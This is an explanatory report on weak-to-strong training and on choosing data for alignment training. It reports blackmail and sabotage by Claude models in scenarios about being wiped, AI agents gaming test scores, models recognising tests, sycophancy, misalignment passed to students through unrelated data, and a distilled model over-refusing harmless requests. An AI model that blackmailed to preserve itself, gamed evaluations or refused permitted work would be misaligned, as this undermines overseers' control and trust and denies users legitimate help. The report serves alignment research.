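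In their theory, the outcome depends on how common atypical examples, such as cows in deserts, are in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels for the student. If the shares are equal, the student always improves on the supervisor once it has enough labels. If they differ, the student can fail to improve even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink as the difference grows. Both models can represent the right answer, so the failure comes from how each learned from its data. Experiments on image datasets with misleading backgrounds and other cues support the theory. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved results when the shares differed widely.

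*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) makes a similar point about sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. If evaluators reliably reward flattery, the student can easily learn to flatter them, because that simple rule lowers the loss on many examples. By contrast, the student can fit a randomly flipped label only by memorising it.

These results rest mostly on errors made by models or designed by researchers. Burns and colleagues proposed a more direct check, which was to have third-graders supervise a strong model.

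### Reasoning written by weaker models

Most of these tasks require only a single label. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, instead trained students on complete maths solutions written by smaller models. One student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its teachers, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, had learned to reason through reinforcement learning and scored 32.2% and 59.0% on MATH.

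| Training of the 7B student | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 25.6% |
| All solutions from the 0.5B teacher | 52.0% | 16.3% |
| Only its correct solutions | 69.2% | 29.3% |
| All solutions from the 1.5B teacher | 71.2% | 34.8% |
| Only its correct solutions | 79.0% | 39.3% |
| Only its wrong solutions | 70.2% | 32.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 80.2% | 42.4% |

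With the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, the student far exceeded both its own earlier score and the teacher's, even when every solution it trained on ended in a wrong answer. The solutions probably helped it organise steps it could already do. The smaller teacher's unfiltered solutions made the student worse, so weak enough targets do more harm than good.

Qwen models without reasoning training were worse teachers. The student scored 67.2% on MATH after training on solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model of this kind, lower than after training on solutions from the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoner.

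The supervision was less weak than it sounds, because the teachers' reinforcement learning and the filter behind the best results both used correct answers. Some of the improvement was in format, since the student scored 14.1% on GPQA before training, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The written steps seem essential. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that when weak teachers supplied only final answers to maths problems, the strong students performed worse than their teachers. A wrong final answer alone contains no sound steps for the student to learn from.

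Weak supervision can also mean unreliable rewards. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with very few problems, noisy rewards, or rewards derived from the model's own outputs. Some models kept improving on new problems as their training reward rose, while others quickly reached the maximum reward by memorising. Llama3.2-3B-Base failed in all three settings. It succeeded after further pretraining on relevant text and SFT on written reasoning had supplied the skill, and the SFT was the necessary part.

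### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

SFT trains the model to copy an answer, even a weak one. Preference tuning trains it on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a model can therefore learn from two answers worse than its own, provided one is better than the other.

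They first tested this on something easy to count, the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 to another with 3 | 6.1 |

SFT pulled the model towards the target, while preference tuning made it add headings until it had far more than any example in the data. The result of 81 headings also illustrates a risk, since the pairs contain no information about when to stop adding them.

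They then applied the method to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open assistant model that averaged 57.2 on 11 tests. Each training pair contained an answer from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, always treated as the better one, and an answer from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. Training raised Tülu's average to 63.4, about the same as with the original Tülu 3 data (63.0), for which much stronger models wrote and graded the answers. Even pairs from models with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters raised it to 59.3, although the better of those two models averaged only 45.8.

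Teacher and student differed in ways the averages don't show. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.1 on MATH, twice the student's 31.2, so the student's improvement there could be ordinary distillation. Instruction following gives clearer evidence of learning from a weaker teacher, because the better teacher scored 64.0 while the student rose from 71.3 to 78.6. In a separate experiment, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers from weaker models lowered its average from 63.9 to 56.1 with SFT but raised it to 64.5 with preference tuning.

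Geng and colleagues prove a version of the result for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the cosine of its angle with the correct direction. Let this be a₀ for the student, a₁ for the better teacher and a₂ for the worse one. Training on their difference starts to improve the student if

(a₁ − a₂)(1 − a₀²) > a₀ × s

where s measures how far the difference between the teachers points towards the student's existing errors. For a student at 0.8 and teachers at 0.5 and 0.3, the left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so s must be below 0.09. With many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular and s is close to zero. Errors that both teachers make equally also cancel out. The danger is a better teacher that shares more of the student's mistakes than the worse one does, and training for too long can also teach the student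 the teachers' own errors.

Larger differences in quality between the paired answers helped only up to a point. Training the student to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model made the student worse. Both answers were much better than the student's own, and both became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid good answers.

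### Why weak and strong targets do different work

A weak target mainly has to show the student what the task is, because the student can be more accurate than the target. Burns and colleagues found some direct evidence for this in the students' internal activations, where training on partly wrong labels made the right answers easier to find. On a group of language tasks, a simple classifier trained with correct labels on the original model's activations averaged 72% accuracy. The same kind of classifier reached 78% after the model had trained on weak labels, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels.

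This also means that weak supervision fails where the student has little existing ability to draw out. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic search for better training methods, using a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. On chat preferences, human researchers had reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 by tuning existing methods, and the agents reached 0.97. The agents could check their test score as often as they liked, and some exploited this by trying many random seeds or working out individual test labels, so 0.97 is probably too high.

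The transfer tests are more informative. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming. Another method, which relied heavily on the student's own untrained judgements, worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where those judgements were much poorer. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it added half a point, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the base model's weak preferences between the answers, though they suspect a better way of questioning the model would have drawn out more.

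When a student outperforms its weak teacher, that isn't evidence that it could have learned from a much stronger one. The student benefits from failing to copy a weak teacher's errors, but if it lacks a fact or a method, a strong teacher's targets have to contain it in a form the student can learn, and whatever the student fails to copy is lost. This distinction isn't absolute, since a small specialist model may contain knowledge that a larger student lacks, and a strong teacher's solutions may only draw out steps the student could already do, as the dispute over a thousand reasoning traces shows.

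## What the evidence implies for alignment data

Alignment data usually shows better behavior than the model's own, whereas weak-to-strong training works when the student is better than its targets. Developers collect examples of an assistant that is more consistently honest, careful and kind than their current model, and train the model to reproduce them. If the model learns only the form of these examples, it will sound honest and kind in familiar conversations but may act quite differently elsewhere.

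### Why shallow alignment is harder to detect than a wrong sum

Honesty and care are harder to grade than arithmetic because they have no answer key. Tone is part of what makes an answer kind, so a grader can't ignore style and mark only the content. The situations that matter most are also rare. A model might answer thousands of questions politely before it first has access to a company's email and a reason to misuse it.

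Whether a statement is honest also depends on who writes it. An accountant who has checked the invoices can truthfully write "I have checked the invoices". A model that learns to write this sentence without checking anything learns to make a false claim from a true target. Schulman's concern about facts therefore also applies to statements a model makes about itself.

A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it recognised them as tests. In that case, a good score shows little about how the model behaves when it thinks the situation is real.

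### Safety training in the model's own words

Reasoning models can become less safe as developers train them on harder problems, and training them on a teacher's safe answers can make them worse at reasoning. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, tried to restore safety using text from the model itself. Their method has three steps:

1. The developer adds an instruction to each harmful request, telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. The model writes its reasoning and a reply. It answers harmless requests without the instruction.
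2. A separate safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, discards unsafe replies.
3. The developer removes the instruction and trains the model on the remaining replies with SFT.

These targets had a perplexity of 1.55 under Qwen3-1.7B, or 0.44 nats of surprisal per token. STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples written by a larger teacher, had a perplexity of 7.35, or 1.99 nats per token.

In the table, "failures" is the average of the harmful-reply rates on three tests and the refusal rate on harmless requests, so lower is better. "Reasoning" is the average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests.

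| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B: failures | Reasoning | Qwen3-4B: failures | Reasoning | R1-distilled 8B: failures | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 64.9 | 22.6 | 74.5 | 39.1 | 67.7 |
| SafeChain (DeepSeek-R1's replies) | 37.6 | 60.9 | 31.6 | 73.9 | 33.7 | 64.1 |
| STAR-1 | 25.6 | 65.0 | 20.4 | 74.6 | 13.6 | 64.5 |
| ThinkSafe | 17.4 | 64.4 | 5.1 | 77.2 | 19.1 | 67.6 |

ThinkSafe had the lowest failure rate on six of the seven models tested, but the table doesn't support a simple rule about distance. STAR-1 was very unfamiliar to Qwen3-1.7B yet didn't harm its reasoning, and on the R1-distilled model it produced a safer student than ThinkSafe did.

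In a more controlled comparison by Lee and colleagues, familiar targets protected reasoning more reliably than they improved safety. The researchers swapped data between Qwen3-1.7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student, both of which had written their replies under the refusal instruction. Each model became worse at reasoning when it trained on the other's replies, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points. That loss may be partly because the R1 student is the weaker reasoner, but the R1 student also got worse after training on the stronger model's replies. However, the R1 student's safety failure rate fell by 14.3 points after training on Qwen3-1.7B's replies, compared with 8.0 points after training on its own.

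A weakness of the safety results is that Llama-Guard-3 both selected the training data and graded the three tests of harmful replies. A model could therefore have improved its scores partly by learning to write what this classifier accepts.

The refusal instruction was essential. Lee and colleagues also tried sampling five replies to each request without the instruction, keeping the request only if all five were safe. A request that the model answers safely half the time has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of passing this filter, while one it answers safely 90% of the time has a 59% chance. The filter therefore removes most of the requests the model could learn from. After training on this data, Qwen3-8B's failure rate rose slightly, from 19.6% to 21.3%. With ThinkSafe, which uses the instruction, it fell to 4.5%.

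Lee and colleagues also prove that, of all the ways to answer a request using only answers that pass the filter, the model's own accepted answers, in their original proportions, have the smallest KL divergence from the original model. If a share α of its answers passes, this divergence is −ln α, which is 0.69 nats when half pass and 3.0 nats when one in twenty does. Shenfeld and colleagues' least-moving labels for the digit network follow the same principle. The refusal instruction shifts the targets away from this minimum but yields many more usable examples. The theorem covers only how little the model has to change, and a small change is good only if the filter accepts the right answers.

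### A teacher that has read a constitution

On-policy distillation is another way to stay close to the model's own text. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* with Qwen3-VL-4B, which accepts images as well as text. The teacher was a copy of the model prompted with a constitution, a set of written principles about which requests are risky and how to respond to them.

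The student became much safer and much less useful. Its score on one safety test rose from 68.6% to 99.5%, but judges found its answers more helpful than the original model's only 25% of the time. Asked how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and explained why experts condemn them, while the student began by declining to help.

The student's answers shared hardly any words with the constitution, so the student wasn't reciting it. Wen and colleagues trace the problem to the teacher, which wrote short, cautious answers when the constitution was in its prompt. Reverse KL then narrowed the student's behaviour further, as expected of a mode-seeking objective. On-policy training keeps the prefixes familiar, but it can still lead the student to give a stock refusal.

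Their remedy is to fine-tune the teacher before it scores anything. For ordinary questions, the teacher trains on the original model's own answers. For safety questions, stronger models write the answers with the constitution in view, and the original model rewords them before the teacher trains on them. After distillation from this teacher, judges preferred the student's answers for safety 77.8% of the time and for helpfulness 81.3% of the time. The student's score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, fell only slightly, from 74.8% to 72.7%.

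When Wen and colleagues left the model's own answers out of the teacher's training data, the student stayed about as safe, but its MathVista score was eight points lower, at 64.6%. This supports keeping some of a model's own text in alignment data. However, leaving out those answers also removed the ordinary questions, so the lower score may come partly from losing practice on ordinary tasks.

### Anthropic's experiments with reasons and examples

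In both of these studies, the desired behaviour was mostly an appropriate reply to a risky request. Anthropic studied behaviour that is harder to teach, namely how a model acts when it has a goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one fictional scenario, Claude handles a company's email, learns that it will be wiped, and finds evidence of an affair that it could use against the person responsible for wiping it. *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

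*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the attempts to fix this. The experiments mostly used older models, which couldn't have read about the test because their pretraining ended before it became public. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of SFT, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

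| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with Claude's own good answers | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that discuss the ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 0–1% |

The second row is surprising because its targets achieved little, even though they were ideal by most measures of distance. The situations closely matched the test, Claude itself wrote the answers, and a judge had removed every case in which Claude did the wrong thing. But in many of the remaining answers, Claude just did its task and ignored the chance to misbehave, so these targets contained the right action without a reason for it.

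The researchers produced the answers in the third row by giving Claude extra instructions as it wrote, such as to oppose deception and to be open about uncertainty. With these instructions, Claude wrote more about its obligations. The researchers removed the instructions before training, and training on these answers worked far better. The action was the same in both datasets, so the explanation probably made the difference.

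In the advice data in the last row, the user rather than Claude faces the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and Claude discusses what to do. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted each answer, then rewrote it while referring to the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Leaving out the rewriting raised misbehaviour to 19%.

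The same model wrote both the successful and the unsuccessful targets, which differed mainly in the quality of their reasons. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, Qwen-3-8B got worse after training on solutions it wrote while it could see the teacher's answer, perhaps because it skipped steps. A model that has read a principle can state it in its reply, and the student can learn it from there.

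Kutasov and colleagues also audited Claude's behaviour automatically in a wider range of situations. Training on dilemmas like the test did not improve the audit results, even with 85 million tokens, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Training on data that closely resembles a test can thus teach a model mostly how to pass that test, while less similar data can teach it behaviour that carries over to other situations. Production models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

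#### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues then trained base models on documents about the constitution, followed by a small amount of ordinary chat. Together with fictional stories about AIs that behave well, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was written to resemble the test, and many described only a difficult conversation. The stories could also describe a character's motives and doubts, which ordinary chat answers seldom include.

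Training on documents taught the constitution's contents better than training on the same material as questions and answers. The gap between the two formats was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that chat training on unfamiliar facts may teach an assistant to make things up, as Schulman also argues.

A model might still memorise the constitution and ignore it. Among the models trained on documents, those that recalled it better also gave better answers about values and blackmailed less, which suggests that they hadn't only memorised it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they believe, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

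The benefits also lasted through later training. A smaller Claude model that started reinforcement learning with the documents and good chat data kept its lead over one that started without them. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the reinforcement-learning tasks helped a little too, although the model never needed the tools.

These results bear unusually directly on alignment, but they come from one company testing its own models with its own audit, and the researchers don't fully understand why the methods work. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. That score shows little about Haiku 4.5, because its training included similar dilemmas, and later models' training data may have included descriptions of the test.

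### How far good behaviour carries over

Seven months after that work, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less encouraging, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, where the obvious dataset failed and the researchers found a good one only after trying many, but it suggests that such successes are not yet typical.

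Training aimed directly at tests can sometimes improve behaviour beyond those tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to improve scores on public tests of ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had not optimised for and in conversations with an automated auditor, and they worked on models more than four times as large. The agents worked on several tests at once for each failure, which may have kept them from overfitting to any one test.

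Restoring good behaviour may be easier than teaching it. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained aligned models on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as harmful medical advice, and the models then misbehaved on other topics and tasks. Training them on almost any kind of good answer, such as sound summaries of sports articles, brought the rate of misbehaviour back to near zero. These models had behaved well shortly before, so the new data only had to restore behaviour they had already learned. The result is weaker evidence that such data would work on a model that never had the behaviour.

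### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Staying close to a model's own outputs means training on its faults too, as in Becker and colleagues' factual experiments. A filter can remove only the faults it recognises, and text can pass on a trait to a model trained on it without showing any sign of that trait.

Cloud and colleagues discovered and named subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. A developer tells a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and has it continue lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. A student trained only on the numbers may start to name the cat as its favourite animal. Askin and colleagues note that misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way, through numbers, code or written reasoning.

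In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a student model picked up its teacher's traits from unrelated outputs when the two shared a base model. Their explanation is that a student with the same starting weights moves towards the teacher when it learns to match the teacher's outputs, whatever those outputs are about. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a more concrete account from other researchers, in which an instruction such as "you love cats" acts on the teacher roughly like a fixed vector added to its internal activations. The student learns a similar vector because this helps it predict the numbers the teacher generates.

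A shared base model helps a teacher's trait pass to a student, but it isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small models on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal and compared them with control students. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in initial weights and pretraining data order, 19% did, with a median increase of under one point. The trait also passed under full fine-tuning, so the effect isn't limited to LoRA, contrary to what the title of the earlier paper suggests.

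A teacher from the same model family as the student may write text that is more familiar to the student, but it may also pass on its hidden traits more strongly. The risk is greatest when the teacher is an altered version of the student, such as a newer model built on the same base. If an unaltered copy of the student writes the data, training can preserve the student's existing faults but cannot transfer new ones from the teacher.

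Larger models can pass on attitudes that matter more than a favourite animal. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. They collected each version's answers to science and reasoning questions into a training set, keeping only correct answers and using the same questions for both sets. They then trained students with different base models on one set or the other and gave them workplace decisions in which the efficient option might hurt someone.

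| Student | Avoided harm after the harm-avoiding teacher | Avoided harm after the harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% |

None of the training text was about safety. Much of the effect came from the roughly 2% of tokens at which the two teachers would have chosen different words. Leaving those tokens out of training reduced the gap between the Granite students from 23.5 points to 9.5, and between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect and sometimes added the rewriter's own influence. Teachers based on a Mistral model had a weaker and less consistent effect, so a developer can't predict from these numbers how much another teacher would pass on.

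On-policy distillation can still pass a teacher's character to the student. When Granite wrote all the text and the teachers only scored it, the two students avoided harm 42.5% and 33.4% of the time. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment passed more strongly through a teacher's scores than through SFT on its answers, and that an aligned teacher could restore good behaviour by scoring the student's text.

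### Choosing a source of alignment data

Each source of targets can fail in its own way, so a developer needs different checks for each.

| Source of targets | Main risk | Check for a merely stylistic result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, filtered | Faults the filter misses; hard cases dropped | Use a different grader, on requests the model used to handle badly | Tested on harmful requests (Lee and colleagues) |
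| A teacher's answers, reworded | The teacher's traits survive | Compare students of two contrasting teachers after the same rewording | Risk tested on alignment (Tang and Yen); most evidence of a benefit is from mathematics and programming |
| The model's own answers, scored by a teacher | Stock refusals; the teacher's traits | Compare length and helpfulness with the original model; audit the teacher | Tested on alignment (Wen and colleagues; Askin and colleagues) |
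| Explanations of principles | Reciting principles without acting on them | Give the model tools and something to gain, in situations unlike the training data | Tested on Claude (Kutasov and colleagues) |
| Human-written answers | Unfamiliar wording; statements true of the writer but not of the model | Compare what the model says it did with a record of what it did | Inferred from mathematics, summaries and factual questions |

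People also make consistent errors, and weak-to-strong studies suggest a model can easily copy them. Human writing may still be the best source of the principles themselves. In Anthropic's method, the values come from a written constitution, and Claude writes most of the training text.

Tests of caution need matching cases where caution is wrong. Lee and colleagues tried an older method that trains a model to refuse at once, with a fixed line instead of reasoning. It cut Qwen3-0.6B's harmful replies on one test from 66% to 12%, but the model then refused 84% of harmless requests, up from 5%. Tang and Yen's harm-avoiding students also became less willing to take the efficient option when only property was at risk, so they had learned some general caution along with concern for people.

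Changing the assistant's name is an easy way to test how deep the imitation goes. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on the name. Testers should also check for faults other than the one they expect, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a trait in the teacher model can produce a different trait in the student.

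Reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable check. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues for inspecting models' internal activations as well. Inspecting activations might also help with models that behave well because they recognise a test.

Some plausible advice about alignment data has no direct support from alignment experiments. The rank-surprisal ratio comes from work on mathematics, and TESSY's separation of style from substance comes from work on programming. The case for choosing targets within the model's knowledge rests on work with factual questions, although it probably applies to honesty too. Experiments on forgetting suggest sampling fresh answers as the model changes, but they measured accuracy rather than character.

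None of these alignment studies varied how familiar the targets were to the model while keeping their content the same. To test this, a developer could take Anthropic's advice data, reword half of it in an unfamiliar style without changing the reasons, and compare the two resulting models in situations unlike the training data. If the models behaved equally well, familiar wording would matter less for alignment than it seems to for mathematics.
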